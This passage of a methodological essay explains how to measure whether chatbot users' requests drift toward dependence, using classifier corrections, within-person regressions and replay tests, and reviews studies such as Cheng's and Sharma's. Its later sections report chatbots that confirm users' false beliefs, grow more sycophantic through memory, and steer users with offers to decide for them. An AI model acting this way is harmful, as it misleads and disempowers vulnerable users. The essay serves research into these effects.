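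Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples but gave no accuracy figure for EmoClassifiersV1. Their survey and trial offer some indirect evidence. Among about 400 surveyed users, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. In the trial, people who started out lonelier showed more emotional cues in their chats, but the researchers saw no similar pattern for people who started with higher questionnaire scores for emotional dependence or problematic use. The classifiers therefore have better support as signs of loneliness than of dependence.

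Some judgments are difficult for any rater. In the Copilot study, agreement was low on whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, which often depends on what the user did after closing the window.

### Why long conversations score higher

Counting a conversation whenever the classifier flags any of its messages biases the results towards long conversations. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, independently each time. It will flag 4.9% of harmless conversations with 10 scored messages and 39% of those with 100. A user whose conversations get longer between January and June will therefore appear to have become more dependent, even if nothing else has changed.

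Phang and colleagues describe a correction. Let N be the number of messages scored, m the number that fired and K the length of a standard conversation. For conversations with at least K messages:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is the chance that K messages picked at random from the conversation would include at least one "yes". With K = 10, a 60-message conversation with one "yes" scores 0.17 instead of 1, and one with six scores 0.68. Conversations with fewer than K messages keep their score of 0 or 1.

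The correction removes the bias in the example above, because harmless conversations of 10 messages or more would all average 4.9%, but it also shrinks real signals. If Irene says once in a 100-message chat that she has stopped ringing her friends, that chat scores only 0.1. Phang and colleagues mostly reported uncorrected figures. They found broadly the same pattern across light and heavy users when they applied the correction, although the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat. A study of drift should report both corrected and uncorrected scores, because a person's chats may well get longer or shorter over time.

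The same bias could affect a finding by Karnam and colleagues. The share of conversations in which participants followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and longer conversations could account for some of that rise.

### False alarms when the behaviour is rare

Even a very accurate classifier can give a misleading trend when the behaviour is rare. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a classifier catches, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose 0.15% of conversations are truly dependent, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 99.5%. Per 100,000 conversations:

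| Situation | Truly dependent | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 150 | 120 | 499 | 0.62% |
| Dependence doubles | 300 | 240 | 499 | 0.74% |
| Specificity slips to 99.3% | 150 | 120 | 699 | 0.82% |

At the starting point, about four in five flags are wrong. A true doubling of dependence raises the flagged share by only 19%, because the number of false alarms barely changes. A software glitch that lowers specificity by 0.2 percentage points raises the share more, by 32%, even though nobody has become more dependent.

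Epidemiologists correct for imperfect medical tests with a formula that also works here:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the starting point, this gives (0.0062 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1), or about 0.15%. When dependence doubles, it gives 0.30%.

But the formula works only if the error rates are right. If specificity has slipped to 99.3% and the researcher still assumes 99.5%, the corrected estimate is 0.40%. This outdated correction produces a false rise of about 167%, compared with 32% without any correction.

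Specificity is hard to measure precisely enough. In a check of 50 harmless conversations, a classifier with 99.5% specificity would make no mistakes 78% of the time, and one with 99.3% specificity would make none 70% of the time. Telling the two apart reliably would take more than 20,000 harmless conversations from each period. Hand checks the size of those by Karnam and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues are useful for finding bad definitions, but they cannot establish a trend in rare behaviour.

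Checking the flagged conversations usually takes less work. In the example, reading 400 of them would show that about 19% were correctly flagged, give or take 4 percentage points. Multiplying the flagged share by this figure gives the share of all conversations that the classifier correctly caught, here 0.12%. Dividing by sensitivity gives 0.15% again. If specificity slips, the proportion of correct flags falls to about 15%, but the estimate stays the same. Sensitivity is still hard to measure because the missed cases are scattered among about 99,000 unflagged conversations, but it won't distort the trend as long as it is stable.

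### Relabelling with one frozen classifier

If the classifier changes, researchers can relabel the old and new conversations with a single frozen version, using the same model, instructions, settings and screening step throughout. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers' performance depends on the language model that runs them, so keeping the same prompts is not enough. A downloadable model is the safest choice because researchers can save a copy that no company will update or withdraw.

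A fixed classifier's error rates can still change over time because the conversations change. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ordinary chats and 2% of harmless roleplay. If roleplay grows from 10% to 20% of these conversations, the false alarm rate rises from 0.38% to 0.56%. Researchers therefore need to hand-check a sample from every period, preferably without the readers knowing which period each conversation came from.

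Hiding the chatbot's replies from the classifier would stop them from influencing its labels, but the classifier couldn't interpret a message such as "Yes, do that" without the reply before it. It would be better to rewrite some replies in a flatter tone, leave the user's messages unchanged and check whether their labels change.

The company can't do any of this for conversations it has already deleted. If it still has the old labels, though, it can run both the old and new classifiers on the same recent conversations. In Irene's case, scoring June's chats with both would show how much of any jump that month came from the change of classifier.

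## Following the same users through the logs

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 established users, and 2% of their requests are for companionship. If 1,000 new users join whose share is 6%, and everyone sends the same number of requests, the overall share doubles to 4% through a composition effect, meaning a change in the mix of users.

The same effect can hide real drift. Suppose instead that requests for companionship rise from 2% to 4% among the established users, while an equal number of newcomers ask only about spreadsheets. The average stays at 2%, so a company that tracks only the average will miss the increase.

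A company that can tell established users from newcomers can split the change into two parts:

change in average = (1 − w) × (E₂ − E₁) + w × (N − E₁)

E₁ and E₂ are the established users' averages before and after, N is the newcomers' average, and w is the newcomers' share of all users. The first part is within-person change and the second is the composition effect. They come to 0 and 2 points in the first example, and to 1 and −1 in the second. If some established users leave, the company has to calculate E₁ and E₂ for those who stayed and add a third part for those who left.

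It also matters whether the average is per user or per request. If the newcomers in the first example send three times as many requests as the established users, 5% of all requests are for companionship, even though the per-user average is still 4%.

### Three ways to measure change within a person

The simplest method compares the start of each person's history with the end. Hicke and Tomlinson did this with the Copilot logs. They divided each user's active days, in order, into quarters and averaged each feature within each quarter. They then subtracted each user's first-quarter average from their last-quarter average and tested whether the mean difference across users was distinguishable from zero.

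These are quarters of a person's active days, so four days of use in one week count the same as four days spread over half a year. Hicke and Tomlinson also dropped every active day after a user's fiftieth. If Irene used the chatbot four days a week, she would reach that limit around the end of March, and the comparison would leave out her April request for a decision.

A second method fits a straight line to each user's history. Phang and colleagues calculated the share of a user's conversations each day that triggered a given classifier, then used the line's slope to measure whether that share was growing. Slopes show differences between people that an overall average hides, but they are very noisy. If every user in a group has a steady true rate of 5% and one conversation a day for 14 days, about half will have no flagged conversations and a slope of exactly zero. For the rest, the slope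 will mostly depend on whether the flagged conversations came early or late, so about a quarter of the group will seem to be rising and another quarter falling, even though no one's true rate has changed.

The third method, a regression with user fixed effects, pools everyone's messages but gives each person their own baseline:

log-odds(yᵢₘ = 1) = αᵢ + β × tᵢₘ

yᵢₘ is 1 if message m from user i shows the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and tᵢₘ is the date of the message in years. The constant αᵢ accounts for everything about user i that stays the same, such as temperament, so β measures the change over time that users have in common. Researchers usually report β as an odds ratio, e to the power of β. With an odds ratio of 1.4 per year, someone who showed the feature in 50% of messages one year would show it in about 58% the next.

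The regression can also include terms for predictable cycles. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use rose from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people also asked for more emotional support. Without a term for weekends, someone whose first few active days were Thursdays and Fridays and whose last few were Saturdays and Sundays would appear to have drifted toward personal use.

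Fixed effects have two drawbacks for studying drift. A β of zero could mean that nobody changed, or that equal numbers of people moved in opposite directions. And in the version above, people who never show the feature contribute nothing to the estimate, so the result describes only those who sometimes do.

### Why tenure, date and joining date cannot all be separated

Irene joined in January, so in June her tenure is five months. Any two of her joining date, her tenure and the current date determine the third, yet each could affect her requests differently. With longer tenure, she may have come to rely on the system. By June there is also a new model, and her colleagues have begun to mention their own chats. People who joined in January may also differ from those who joined later.

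Suppose a company finds these shares of dependent requests:

| | In April | In June |
|---|---|---|
| Users who joined in January | 5% | 7% |
| Users who joined in April | 2% | 4% |

One explanation is that everyone starts at 2% and gains a point for each month of use. Another is that length of use has no effect. Instead, everyone's percentage rises by a point a month because of the news or the product, and the people who joined in April were 3 points less inclined to depend on a chatbot to begin with. Both explanations, and any mixture of the two, fit all four figures exactly. Collecting more users with the same pattern would not help tell them apart.

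User fixed effects cannot separate the effect of tenure from that of calendar date. They remove the effect of joining date, which never changes for a given person, but tenure and calendar date still advance together, one day at a time, so β measures their combined effect.

Researchers can still learn from bends in the trend. If people change mainly in their first month, the January group's line will bend in February and the April group's in May. A new model released in April would bend both lines in April. Researchers can't separate the three effects in the straight part of the trend unless they assume one effect is zero or the company randomly delays a feature for some users.

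Data from a single moment cannot resolve this ambiguity. In the March edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude users by how long ago they had signed up, using conversations from one week in February 2026. Among people who had joined a year earlier, 38% of conversations were about personal matters, compared with 44% among the newest users. People who had joined at least six months earlier were also more likely to use Claude for work and to refine a task with it step by step, and less likely to hand over the whole task in one instruction.

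People who had used Claude longer used it less for personal matters, but this is weak reassurance because, within a single week of data, longer tenure only means an earlier joining date. Those who joined earlier may have been programmers who never wanted to discuss their personal lives with Claude. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also that the comparison leaves out everyone who joined a year earlier and had since stopped using it.

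The same problem affects the report's most striking result. Claude judged conversations by longer-standing users about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was 3 points among conversations about the same narrow task, and 4 after adding controls for model, type of use and country. Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing. That may be right, but longer-standing users could still differ from newer ones in other ways, even when their conversations are similar.

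The report also shows personal use rising from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, which may partly reflect a change in the mix of users. Anthropic mentions an influx of casual users, but newcomers are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because even the year-old accounts, at 38%, were above November's average for all users. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% over the same period, partly because of student holidays, and that drop increased the other categories' shares. With coursework excluded from both totals, personal use still rose from about 43% to 48%.

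### Little change over weeks and months

Copilot's users as a group changed a lot between April and September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, and requests to write or edit something rose from 6% to 12%. Individual users changed much less. Over a user's history, sentences grew 6–10% longer, and the share of completed tasks rose by 2% at most. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that the changes in the population were about three times as large as those within individuals, and that the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as those within individuals. Heavy users also behaved differently from the start.

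In one case the two trends ran in opposite directions. The average number of messages per conversation rose by about half across the population but fell among people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days. The overall trend therefore wasn't evidence that individuals in this group were having longer conversations.

Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the population trends to newcomers with different habits. To check, they took people who used Copilot on only one to four days and grouped them by when they first appeared. The later groups differed from the earlier ones in much the same way as the population had changed. This check is not conclusive by itself, because the later groups also used Copilot later, when the product or the news may have been different. Their explanation is convincing mainly because established users changed so little over the same months.

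The threefold gap probably exaggerates how stable people are, because the population had six months to change, while someone who joined in July had at most three. But the shorter time cannot explain why messages per conversation fell for some users while the population's average rose.

The study is weak evidence for or against the three worrying directions of drift, because it did not measure dependence, isolation or extremity. Its 30 subject categories include small talk but not relationships or personal advice, so Irene could go from asking for a polite message to her sister to asking for a decision about the family lunch without a recognizable change in the data. The data are also from 2024, and Hicke and Tomlinson note that changes in different directions among users may have cancelled each other out.

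Research on wording also suggests that habits form quickly. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) examined about 140,000 conversations from 7,955 WildChat addresses in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*. They separated what each opening message asked for from how the user phrased it, then converted both parts into numerical vectors to measure how similar they were to the user's earlier ones. The average long-term user had two to four ways of phrasing requests within about five conversations and rarely added more after that.

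Users' requests did not settle the way their wording did. They kept making new kinds of request at a steady rate, about two for every three conversations. By the formulas Zhu and colleagues fitted, a user would have made about 14 kinds of request after 20 conversations, using only three or four phrasings. Irene might begin with "Can you help me" in both January and June and want something quite different each time. The study is therefore good evidence that people's wording is stable, but not that their requests are.

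Zhu and colleagues also used a check that would be valuable in any study of drift. Successive messages from the same user became more alike over time, but the later points on that curve included only people who had stayed long enough to reach them, and those people may be more repetitive. To test this, they shuffled each user's conversations into a random order and drew the curve again. The same people still counted at every point, but the trend almost disappeared, so it must have come from the order of the conversations rather than a change in who was left.

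Zhu and colleagues' claim about the influence of early habits is less secure. People who typed "please" in their first five conversations used it 11.5 times as often later on as people who didn't. To rule out natural politeness as the explanation, the researchers gave each user a baseline tendency in their model. But the model assumes that this baseline is unrelated to what the user typed early on. Polite people are more likely to type "please" from the start, so much of the effect could be due to temperament.

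When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again. People also phrased requests for social and emotional support more distinctively than requests for any other type of task. A change in someone's phrasing might therefore be an early sign that they have begun to use the chatbot for support.

Phang and colleagues came closer to measuring dependence, because they applied their emotional-cue classifiers to about 6,000 heavy voice users over three months. For most users and most classifiers, the rate of flagged cues stayed flat or fell during that time. It rose for a small group of users.

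The slopes come from users with at least 14 active days, roughly the more active half of the group. As the example of the steady 5% users showed, chance would produce some rising and some falling slopes even if nobody had changed. But chance would not favor falling slopes, so the larger number of them probably reflects something real. Voice mode had only been released that autumn, and some users may have flirted with it or told it secrets at first and then lost interest. Users also entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use, which may matter.

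The analysis covered only voice conversations. If Irene had started by talking to the chatbot in the evenings and later switched to typing, she would have had fewer active days in the data, and her typed requests for company would not have counted. Each day counted equally, whether the user had one conversation or twenty.

### Gradual rises over years

Donated histories cover a much longer period, and they show more change. Karnam and colleagues found that companionship became more common between May 2024 and mid-2025. Companion conversations also grew from the shortest of the three types to about the same length as those in which ChatGPT acted as an adviser or assistant. Those two roles remained far more common, and more than 80% of participants used each every month.

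The subjects of conversation changed too. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations about programming was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and the share about mathematics was 36% lower. The share about health was 33% higher, mental health 19% higher and roleplay 186% higher. These figures pool all the conversations, and some donors had many more than others (the average was 461, with a standard deviation of 531), so a few donors who roleplayed often could account for much of the increase in roleplay.

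Karnam and colleagues measured the variety of participants' topics with Shannon diversity, an index that is zero when every conversation is on one topic and rises as conversations spread more evenly over more topics. It increased from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025, equivalent to going from an even spread over about three topics to an even spread over five or six. But the index also depends on how much people chat. Someone with three conversations in a month cannot score above 1.1, however varied their interests. Some of the increase may therefore be due only to participants using ChatGPT more.

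InVivoGPT has the linked histories needed to measure how individual users change over time. But its published trends are monthly averages over whoever was active that month, so they may partly reflect changes in which users were active.

Cheng and colleagues did separate the two. Their September 2026 study covers 140,834 messages that 52 donors had sent to ChatGPT or Claude since December 2022. They looked for what they call oracle use, in which a person asks a chatbot for a judgment on a personal matter instead of for help reaching their own. Irene's messages include three of its four forms. In February she asked the chatbot to write a personal message for her, in March to judge whether her sister had been unfair, and in April to make a decision. The fourth form is asking it to interpret someone's feelings or behaviour. Each form has a counterpart that leaves the judgment to the user, such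 as asking for options before making a decision.

With user fixed effects, the odds that a personal question took the oracle form rose by 40% a year (95% confidence interval 20% to 63%). In a second regression, Cheng and colleagues separated changes within each donor's history from differences between donors whose histories were centred on earlier or later dates. The within-person rise was 35% a year, so the same people in this sample did change how they asked personal questions. The difference between donors was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

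The forms did not all move together:

| Type of request | Change in odds per year, within the same person |
|---|---|
| Interpret a person or situation | +76% |
| Make or approve a decision | +24% |
| Offer options without choosing | −19% |
| Write a personal message | −48% |

Oracle use stayed roughly flat as a share of all messages, including those about code or recipes, partly because requests for personal messages fell. Without the writing categories, its odds rose by 30% a year on that measure too. Whether users became more dependent is therefore partly a question of whether asking a chatbot to write a message to one's sister counts as handing over a judgment. It probably does if the user lets the chatbot decide what to say, but probably not if the user only wants help with the tone.

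Messages per person also doubled each year, and the number of oracle requests grew by a factor of about 2.3. The share of Irene's personal questions that are oracle requests shows whether she has become more inclined to hand over a judgment when she has one to make. The count shows how many judgments she hands over, which could double just because she uses the chatbot twice as much. Oracle requests as a share of all messages show whether they are crowding out her other uses of the chatbot, and on average they were not.

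This is the best published evidence of within-person drift towards dependence, but it comes from only 52 volunteers, all of whom already used AI regularly for personal matters. Each regression also does not separate tenure from calendar date. While the donors gained experience, the models changed several times and asking them for advice became more normal, so we can't tell from the estimate which of these mattered.

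### Whether the studies conflict

The results seem to point in different directions:

| Study | Time covered | What it measured | Compares people with themselves? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Up to 6 months in 2024 | Purpose, subject and style | Yes | Small changes |
| Phang and colleagues | 3 months from late 2024 | Emotional cues in voice chats | Yes | Mostly flat or falling, with a small rising group |
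| Karnam and colleagues | January 2023 to October 2025 | Companion exchanges | Not in the published averages | Rising |
| Cheng and colleagues | December 2022 to August 2026 | Requests for personal judgments | Yes | Rising as a share of personal questions, flat as a share of all messages |
| Anthropic | 1 week in February 2026 | Personal use | No | Lower among long-standing users |

Much of the disagreement disappears once we make the measures comparable. In the InVivoGPT data, the proportion of participants who had at least one companion exchange in a month rose from about 40% to nearly 70%. This proportion rises with the volume of use. If everyone sent twice as many messages of the same kind, 40% would become 64%, because the 60% with no such exchange would fall to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

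That calculation assumes everyone has the same underlying rate. Rates differ between people, so the true effect of doubling would be smaller. Karnam and colleagues do not report how fast their donors' use grew, but a doubling over the roughly 13 months from May 2024 to mid-2025 is plausible, since Cheng and colleagues found that rate of growth in a similar sample. Volume could therefore account for a large part of the increase.

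The rise in the average share of companion exchanges, from 5.7% to 9.1%, is better evidence of a change in what people wanted. But it was slow, at 3.4 points over 13 months, or about 0.8 points in three months, the length of the study by Phang and colleagues. A change that small would not be detectable in one person's slope. For the user with 14 conversations and a steady 5% rate, chance alone would typically make the fitted line rise or fall by about 19 points between the first day and the last. Mostly flat slopes over three months are therefore compatible with a gradual rise over a year or more.

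The studies also observed people at different stages. Phang and colleagues selected users who were already among the heaviest, and whose habits may have formed before the tracking began. The donated histories go back to each user's first conversation, so they include the period when someone like Irene goes from asking about spreadsheets to asking about family quarrels, but they leave out people who soon gave up on ChatGPT.

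The Copilot results are also compatible with the donated histories, because someone's mix of factual lookups and writing tasks can stay the same while their few personal requests become more dependent. The Economic Index comparison is compatible with them too, because long-standing Claude users' rate of personal use could be low now but still higher than when they joined.

Most people's use appears to change little over a few months, while some people who keep using a chatbot for years appear to gradually ask it for more companionship and more personal judgments. The evidence for this gradual change comes from 352 donors at most, and the studies cannot show how much of it results from long use itself.

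Karnam and colleagues could narrow this down by analyzing InVivoGPT further, without collecting new data. They could apply user fixed effects to the share of companion exchanges, control for each donor's monthly volume, and plot the results separately for people who joined in 2023, 2024 and 2025. If the share rose in all three groups together after May 2024, the cause would more likely be the new model or some other event that spring. If it rose most in each group's own first few months, whatever the date, the cause would more likely be tenure.

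## Separating change in the user from change in the model

Suppose the chatbot ends a reply in April with "Would you like me to decide for you?" and Irene types "Yes". The log now contains a dependent request that the chatbot suggested. If the new April model makes such offers more often than the old one, Irene's requests will change even if she is no more inclined to hand over decisions than before.

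### Requests the chatbot proposes

Karnam and colleagues measured how often their 300 donors followed the chatbot's suggestions. They looked for chatbot replies that ended with a follow-up question or a request for more information, and had GPT-4o label whether the user followed it. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns and ignored one in 24.6%. The chatbot made no suggestion in the other 57.1%, so users followed about 43% of the suggestions they received.

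The share of conversations in which users followed a chatbot's suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o. Users may have become more compliant, but the chatbot may also have made more suggestions. For example, if it went from making suggestions in 15% of turns to 45%, and users accepted 43% of them throughout, the share of turns with a followed suggestion would triple from about 6% to 19%.

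Both the chatbot's behavior and its users' behavior probably changed. The chatbot tried to steer a growing share of participants. At first, fewer participants followed at least one suggestion in a month than passed one over, but the share who followed one had caught up by early 2025. This doesn't show that people became easier to lead, because the newer suggestions may have been more useful. The labels were also right only 75% of the time.

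The language on each side is clearer evidence of a change in the model, because human-like wording doubled in ChatGPT's messages, to about 60%, but stayed level in users' messages. Users disclosed personal data in 26% of turns when the chatbot's language was human-like and 20% when it wasn't. A warmer chatbot may lead users to disclose more, but people who disclose something painful also tend to get warmer replies.

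A study of drift in users' requests should score them twice, once with accepted suggestions included and once without. The first message of each conversation is a good source of unprompted requests. Accepted suggestions still matter, because someone who says yes to "Shall I decide?" has handed over a decision. If that person later starts asking for decisions unprompted, they may have learned to do so from the chatbot's offers.

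### What the disempowerment study measured

The same difficulty affects the largest study of worrying conversations. Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A change in behaviour or the loss of a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they own a GPS device is not disempowered.

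A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Anthropic's summary gives these approximate rates for the 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025:

| Potential for | How it arises | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms or supplies false beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
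| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The study also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment in 1 in 1,200, severe reliance in 1 in 2,500, and severe authority projection (for example, treating the AI as a master or divine authority) in 1 in 3,900.

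About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software development accounted for some 40% of all conversations, so an average over all of Claude's traffic would give little information about someone like Irene.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, of action distortion in 0.018%, and of value judgment distortion in none. They regard these figures as probable lower bounds, since people who regret a message may never return to say so. But at rates this low, a few false positives per 10,000 conversations could make the figures too high instead.

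The three distortion scales rate the user and the AI together, which is the main problem for a study of drift. Suppose Irene asks in both March and June, "My sister is doing this to humiliate me, isn't she?" If the March model suggests other explanations and the June model agrees with her, her score for reality distortion will rise even though she typed the same words. The amplifying factors depend more on the user's side of the conversation, so it helps to compare them with the distortion scales.

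### Why the rate rose in 2025

Sharma and colleagues measured the trend in at least 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Amplifying factors, particularly vulnerability, also rose. Signs of actual disempowerment increased in the summer and fell towards the end of the period.

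The researchers discuss several explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the rated conversations show |
|---|---|---|
| People raised riskier topics | No rise within each topic | Risky topics grew, but rates within them rose too |
| New models gave worse replies | A jump at release, mainly on scales that rate the reply | A rise over several months, including in users' vulnerability |
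| People's lives became harder | More distress outside the chatbot as well | More vulnerability, but no outside measure |
| People became more open | The same people disclosing more over time | More vulnerability, but no tracking of individuals |
| Different people gave ratings | No rise among people who rated throughout | No tracking of individuals |
| Better models left fewer plain errors to rate | A higher share of worrying conversations, but no more of them per user | A higher share, which fits but doesn't test the second part |

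A better model can raise the share of rated conversations that are worrying, even if their number stays the same. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 40 are worrying and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, users will rate only 700 conversations, and the worrying share will rise from 4% to 5.7%.

The releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 roughly coincided with the sharp increase. Sharma and colleagues argue that the releases cannot fully explain it, because the rise took months. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a sudden change in the model would look gradual if users switched to it gradually. The rise in vulnerability is better evidence that something other than the replies changed. Still, people could disclose more to a model that is pleasanter to confide in, so a change in the model could also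 raise measured vulnerability.

Anthropic reports that its models have become less sycophantic across generations. A change in what users ask is therefore less likely to come from increasingly flattering replies, although a model can improve on average and still be sycophantic in long, personal conversations.

The researchers think several causes probably acted together, and the data don't support a more specific conclusion. They could learn a little more by comparing conversations with different models in the same month. If the rate rose just as fast among people still using an older model, the new models' replies could not be the whole cause. But people choose their models, so differences between users of older and newer models would be hard to interpret.

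### Approval ratings

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own. It was above average when the user had adopted a false belief, presumably because people don't know that they have been misled.

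These ratings do not show that people prefer disempowering answers, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. People who ask about relationships might also rate more generously than people who ask about code, although the researchers report that the pattern held across topics.

They also tested whether training would reward such answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A preference model, the kind of software that scores answers during training, then selected the answers it scored highest. The selected reply was about as likely to be disempowering no matter how many answers it was chosen from. So although users appeared to like disempowering replies, this preference model neither favoured nor discouraged them much.

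### When the chatbot changes without a new release

A chatbot's behaviour can also change while the underlying model stays the same. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 386 conversations in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. The chatbot kept its memory between sessions. A classifier sorted each user message into one of five states, such as distress over an event, inner distress or seeking help, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, validation or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated how likely each type of reply was for each user state.

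The chatbot asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions over time. The estimated probability of asking one fell by about 6.5 percentage points a week when an outside event had caused the distress, and by 8.3 points a week for inner distress. The chatbot also increasingly responded to inner distress by setting boundaries or referring people elsewhere. A check using simple counts confirmed the decline in follow-up questions for distress caused by outside events. The counts also showed a decline for inner distress, but it was no longer statistically significant.

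If users had brought different problems in later weeks, that could have explained the decline. But the mix of user states showed no detectable shift (p = 0.578). A high p-value alone doesn't prove that nothing changed, because a small study can miss a real difference. More reassuringly, the measured difference between weeks was tiny, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chu and colleagues also recalculated each week's rate of follow-up questions as if the mix had stayed the same as in week 1:

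adjusted rate in week w = Σₛ (share of state s in week 1) × (rate of questions in state s in week w)

The adjusted rate fell by 6.3 points over the study and the actual rate by 6.2, so changes in the mix of states explain none of the decline. The same formula would work for drift in requests, with topics in place of states.

The five states are so broad that Irene could be in "inner distress" in both week 1 and week 4 while saying much more about it the second time. The researchers accept that they cannot rule this out. The decline might also be a harmless effect of memory, because a chatbot with the quarrel already stored in memory has less need to ask about it. The study had no group without memory, so it cannot show whether memory caused the change. It does show that recording which model answered is not enough to establish that a user received the same treatment throughout.

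### Comparing behaviour before and after a release

An event study looks for a change in users' behaviour at a known date, such as the day a company replaces its default model. For user i at time t, with a release at time T:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + b × t + d × Aₜ + c × Aₜ × (t − T)

Here y is the share of requests that are dependent, αᵢ is user i's baseline and b is the existing trend. A is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The coefficient d measures a sudden jump, and c measures a change in the slope. If the new model offers to make decisions more often, accepted offers should produce a jump within days. If people slowly learn to rely on it, the slope should change instead.

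In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that chatbots learn people's views and repeat them back, so that the ideas people raise become less varied. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages over a year of WildChat data, concentrating on concepts related to morality, politics or religion, and looked for changes in the slope. The trend in diversity turned downwards at all three dates when WildChat switched to a newer version of a GPT model.

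The results were weaker when the researchers followed individuals. They analyzed the most active 1% of users, controlling for identity, date, language and several other factors. Version changes were associated with lower diversity in all six variants of the analysis, but the association was statistically significant in only two, and not in the main one (p = 0.07). Over the whole year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

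Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary. That seems right, because there are only three dates and other events near any of them could have affected the trend. A new version may also reduce variety by attracting different users or being better at a narrower set of tasks, even if it doesn't repeat users' views back to them. And less varied requests are not necessarily more extreme, dependent or isolating.

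Updates to companion apps cause more obvious disruption. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT. The researchers compared the 30 days before and after an update to each. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay, and the share of negative posts about it rose from 13% to 38%. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder, and the share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33%.

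These updates are useful natural experiments because the company changed the product for reasons unrelated to any one user's life. But the study measured public posts, not requests. Some of the increase may come from a change in who posts, since unhappy users have more reason to post after an update. Request logs would have a different problem, because if an app stops allowing erotic roleplay, users will soon stop asking for it, whether or not they still want it.

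### Replaying the same requests

Researchers can measure change in the model directly by sending it messages that don't change. For Irene, they could do it like this:

1. Choose a fixed set of her messages from January to June, with enough of each conversation for the message to make sense.
2. Send every message to both the January model and the April model, several times each, because replies vary.
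3. Score the replies with one frozen classifier, for example for agreement, offers to decide and suggestions to contact a friend.
4. Repeat the test with the same model, with and without her stored memory.

The messages in step 3 are identical, so any difference must come from the model or its settings. Step 4 isolates memory. Jain and colleagues did something similar with their students' memory profiles. Besides agreement, they measured how closely the answers reflected the user's viewpoint. This measure increased only when the model could correctly infer that viewpoint from the context, so a replay with an invented profile could miss an effect that appears with a real one.

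*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and found that they may increase sycophancy. It describes three steps in which a system extracts short notes from a conversation, later retrieves the relevant ones, and inserts them into the model's input. Replay can change one step at a time. If replies become more flattering only when the system retrieves notes about Irene's quarrel, the company could fix the retrieval without removing memory.

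A company has to run replay before it retires the old model. Replay also works properly for only one reply at a time. Irene's second message responded to the January model's reply, and she might have written something else after a different one. Replay can show that the April model would have offered to make her decision, but not whether she would have accepted or asked it to make another the next day.

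### Letting the system lead

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combines real people's viewing records with bot audits to follow the system for longer. Viewing records alone cannot show what people would have watched without recommendations, and ordinary audits, in which a bot follows the recommendations, have no real person to compare with.

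For each of 125 real users, four bots watched the same 60 videos the user had watched, so that YouTube had the same history for all of them. One bot then watched the user's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one followed the top recommendation in the sidebar, one followed a random sidebar recommendation and one followed a random homepage recommendation. The difference between the videos the user chose and those a recommendation-following bot watched estimates how much the user's own choices contributed to what they watched.

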